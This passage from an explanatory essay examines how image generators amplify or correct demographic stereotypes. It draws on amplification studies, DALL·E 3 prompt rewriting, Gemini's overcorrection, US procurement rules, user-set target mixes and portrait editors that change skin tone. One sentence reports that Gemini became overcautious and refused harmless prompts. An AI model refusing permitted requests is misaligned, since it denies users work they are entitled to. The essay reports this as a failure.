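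The opposing view is that models amplify stereotypes, though whether they do depends on what their output is compared with. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compares the gender of generated workers with labour statistics. The generator Gen-4 exaggerated the real gender imbalance in jobs by about 44%, while Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2 showed less imbalance than the real workforce. Models therefore commonly amplify real-world imbalances, but not inevitably.

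Comparison with the training data is harder. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined 62 occupations in two early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training pictures were public. They measured amplification as

|*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training pictures. In their example, 25% of the training pictures of engineers showed women but only 10% of the generated ones did, which gives 40 − 25 = 15 points.

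Much of this gap came from the way people write captions. Captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected: 68% of those for female mechanics did so, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Suppose 20 of 100 pictures of mechanics show women. If we remove the captions that mention gender, about 6 women and 56 men remain, so women make up only 10% of the rest. A model that learned from these pictures what a plain "mechanic" looks like would draw 10% women without amplifying anything. The measured amplification shrank as Seshadri and colleagues made the captions and prompts more alike:

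| Captions used for the comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Those most similar to the prompt that don't mention gender | 4.35 |
| The same captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure makes the model look better than it is, because many of those captions state the gender and the model only has to follow them. For captions that don't state it, the figure was 2.05. The study also covers only gender and occupation, so it doesn't show how much of the link between wealth and skin tone comes from the data. It doesn't help users much either, because they type short prompts, and a short prompt for an engineer still produces women in 10% of images.

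*How I Met Your Bias* (2025) treats the training-data baseline as hard to estimate for the same reason, and for Stable Diffusion it measures only how bias changes with the generator's settings. One such setting is the text weight *w* from classifier-free guidance. According to Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, an ordinary model follows its data at a weight of 1, and higher weights push the output towards the majority group. A simplified version of their formula, which treats everyone in a group as fitting the prompt equally well, shows why:

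ratio of group A to group B = (ratio without a prompt) × (fit of prompt to A / fit of prompt to B)^*w*

Suppose that, without a prompt, a model draws light-skinned and dark-skinned people equally often, and that "affluent" fits the light-skinned ones twice as well. With a prompt weight of 1, light-skinned people outnumber dark-skinned people 2 to 1 and make up 67% of the output. With a weight of 5, the ratio is 2⁵, or 32 to 1, and their share is 97%. So the finished product can exaggerate a skew in the training data even when the model itself reproduces that skew accurately.

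Kim and colleagues counter this by adjusting the estimate the network makes without text, by an amount that depends on the prompt. In their tests on three image models, this kept the groups' shares steadier across different weights without reducing image quality. But the adjustment requires access to the model's internals, and it doesn't determine what the shares should be.

### When the correction distorts

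Companies have often used a cheaper remedy, prompt rewriting, which adds words to the user's prompt before it reaches the image model. Baum and Villasenor studied it in OpenAI's DALL·E 3 in *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024). When they asked for "a group of rich people", the system rewrote the prompt to begin with "A diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of the 20 resulting pictures showed some diversity. When they asked for just "rich people", the rewritten prompt didn't mention diversity, and the pictures showed little of it. The words "a group of" seemed to trigger the correction, though they have nothing to do with whether a picture is likely to be stereotyped.

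The prompt "a successful person" did not trigger it. All 20 pictures showed someone who appeared to be a young white man. If 14% of the model's pictures for this prompt showed someone who looked different, a set of 20 like this would occur only about 5% of the time. The expanded prompts included nothing about age, sex or ethnicity, so the image model itself must have supplied the stereotype. "Successful" was also one of the words that went with lighter skin in Gietema's test.

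Google's correction failed in the opposite way. In February 2024 it added pictures of people to its Gemini chatbot, and users soon showed that Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google paused the feature three weeks after the launch, as Raghavan (2024) announced in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports the company's explanation that it had tried to make Gemini draw varied people but had overlooked prompts for which variety was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts.

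Critics of correction have a good case, but it applies less widely than it seems to. The pictures of soldiers were wrong because the historical record shows roughly what those soldiers looked like. There is no such record of what a successful person looks like, so varying those pictures doesn't falsify anything. Baum and Villasenor similarly say that a street scene in Reykjavik should show a different mix of people from one in Tokyo. A correction has to take account of what the prompt already implies, which a fixed trigger phrase can't do.

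The Gemini case also reached US policy. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order criticizes a major AI model for changing the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. It doesn't name the model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* connects the passage with Gemini and with Meta's image generator, Imagine.

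The order uses pictures as an example, but its rules cover only the language models that federal agencies buy. Those models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. A hidden instruction to add "diverse" to prompts could break this rule, though it might not if the user could see it. A model that learned a link between wealth and light skin from its training pictures wouldn't break the rule, because nobody encoded the link intentionally.

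Agencies have since applied the order unevenly. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget told them to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. For image generators, it asked them only to use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documents to request from the seller.

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, then softened its own contract clause. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency dropped the clause's ban on ideological judgments and now requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. The government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers products in which a language model is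 a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

One day later, the Pentagon issued contract templates for enforcing the original principles and called compliance with the White House directives mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). All these rules apply to government purchases, so they don't govern what Apple's Image Playground may draw on a person's own phone.

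### Letting the user choose the mix

If people disagree about the right mix of faces, a generator could let them choose it. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) built a system in which the user sets a target, such as equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, or the actual make-up of a profession in a given country. A language model looks up the statistics if necessary and records its sources and confidence. It then writes a separate prompt for each group, and the system makes pictures from these prompts in the chosen proportions.

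Nizam and Davis measured error by adding up the squared differences between each group's actual share and its target. With three equal target shares, the error is 0 for a perfect match and 0.67 if every face falls in the same group. Across 30 occupations, their method reduced the average error from 0.129 to 0.030 on their main generator, a photorealistic version of Stable Diffusion. In high-status jobs, people with the two darkest of six skin types rose from under 2% of the pictures to 30%.

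Two older correction methods produced a larger error than making no correction. One of them, EntiGen, gave dark skin to 78% of the people in high-status jobs and 93% of those in low-status jobs. Nizam and Davis attribute this to captions, which seldom mention light skin when describing a person in a high-status job but mention dark skin more often. Adding "light skin" to a prompt therefore has little effect, while adding "dark skin" has a strong one. Seshadri and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in captions for female mechanics.

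The system also handled prompts about poverty, such as "someone struggling financially", which produced stereotypical skin tones without correction. Nizam and Davis did not consider real poverty statistics a suitable target, so they aimed for equal shares of all six skin types, and the results came close.

Open targets also have drawbacks. The language model may get the statistics wrong, and a user may choose a target that excludes people. Naming a group in the prompt could also change the clothes or the background, a possibility Nizam and Davis did not test. The method works by dividing a batch of pictures among groups, so it can't help a user who wants one portrait of himself.

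### Is it a bug to alter the person in the photo?

Luu argues that the change is a fault, and that explaining it doesn't excuse it. He imagines asking a garage's chatbot to book a change to winter tyres and getting an oil change instead, because that is the most common appointment. That may explain the error, but the chatbot is still broken. Luu also looked at the top three Reddit threads about autocorrect bugs. Only 2 of the 255 comments denied that the errors were bugs, and the same person wrote both. By contrast, he says, when an image generator does the opposite of what the user wants, it is not unusual for half the commenters to deny that this is a bug.

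The argument doesn't apply to pictures made from words alone. "A doctor" can mean a white doctor, so a single picture of one is not an error.

The argument is much stronger for portrait editing, although the comparison with the garage isn't quite exact. The customer named the tyres, while Wang never wrote that her face should stay the same. A request for a professional photo also invites some changes, such as new clothes or a tidier background. But you have little reason to upload a photo of yourself unless you want the result to look like you.

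Gietema asked for cartoons, which can't match a photo exactly. If the app had made all his portraits slightly too light, the drawing style could explain it. But he has only one skin tone, so if the "affluent" and "poor" portraits differed in skin tone and not just in lighting, at least one of them was wrong.

On this view, showing a fault doesn't require statistics. The Playground AI founder's comparison with a single roll of a die is a fair reply to a claim about the tool's general tendency, but not to a customer whose own portrait is wrong. Gietema could not reproduce the change with other photos, which suggests that the fault was uncommon but doesn't make the original portraits correct.

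Luu's argument shows less about prejudice, since a generator that changed faces at random would be just as broken. Calling the change a stereotype requires evidence that it follows a pattern. Luu is also unsure how easily companies could fix the problem. He hasn't worked on machine learning since 2014, and some people with more recent experience told him that it is very hard, perhaps impossible for now. That difficulty may be a reason to forgive the maker or to warn users, but the face is still wrong.

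### Describing the person in the prompt

In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested one remedy on the editors that lightened most of the portraits described in the previous section. They had an AI model describe seven features of the person in the photo, including skin tone, eyes, nose and hair, and put this description before the editing instruction. The description avoided racial labels, and they did not change the editors themselves.

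The reported results are for FLUX.2-dev, the editor that had changed people's race the most. On a scale from 1 (no change) to 5, the remedy lowered its race-change scores by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people. The scores fell most for the groups whose race the editor had changed most.

However, the size of these improvements is doubtful. The average reduction across the seven racial groups is 0.87 points, but the editor's average score before the remedy was 1.62. If the groups were about equally large, as the study's design implies, the average score afterwards would be 0.75, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. Perhaps the reductions cover only some of the pictures, such as those with the worst changes.

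The descriptions also lowered the editors' scores for carrying out the requested edit by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. Raising the photo weight in the editing formula involves a similar trade-off. A description also requires another model to identify the skin tone in the photo, and that model can misjudge an ambiguous photo too.

If users have to write such descriptions themselves, the extra work falls mainly on the people whose faces the editor tends to change. Seo and colleagues therefore argue that an editor should preserve a person's features unless the user asks to change them. Apple could also have let users correct a misread face by hand, for example with the skin-tone picker that the 2024 app already had for generic figures.

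### What Apple changed

Apple's later versions may have made the fault less likely. With iOS 26, in 2025, the portraits resembled their subjects more closely. With iOS 27, in 2026, Apple moved Image Playground to a new model on Private Cloud Compute and let users create photorealistic pictures and edit existing photos.

A server can run a much larger model than a phone can, and a larger model may read faces more accurately. This would help if the old app changed Gietema's skin tone because it misread his photo. But a larger model would not necessarily remove a link between "affluent" and light skin. The commercial generators that Maurya and colleagues tested also ran on servers, and they strongly linked high income to lighter skin.

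Photorealism also makes any remaining error more serious, because a realistic edit that lightens someone's skin, unlike a cartoon, can pass for an ordinary photo of that person. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Gietema's test on the iOS 26 or iOS 27 version, so it is not known whether words about wealth still change skin tone in the app.
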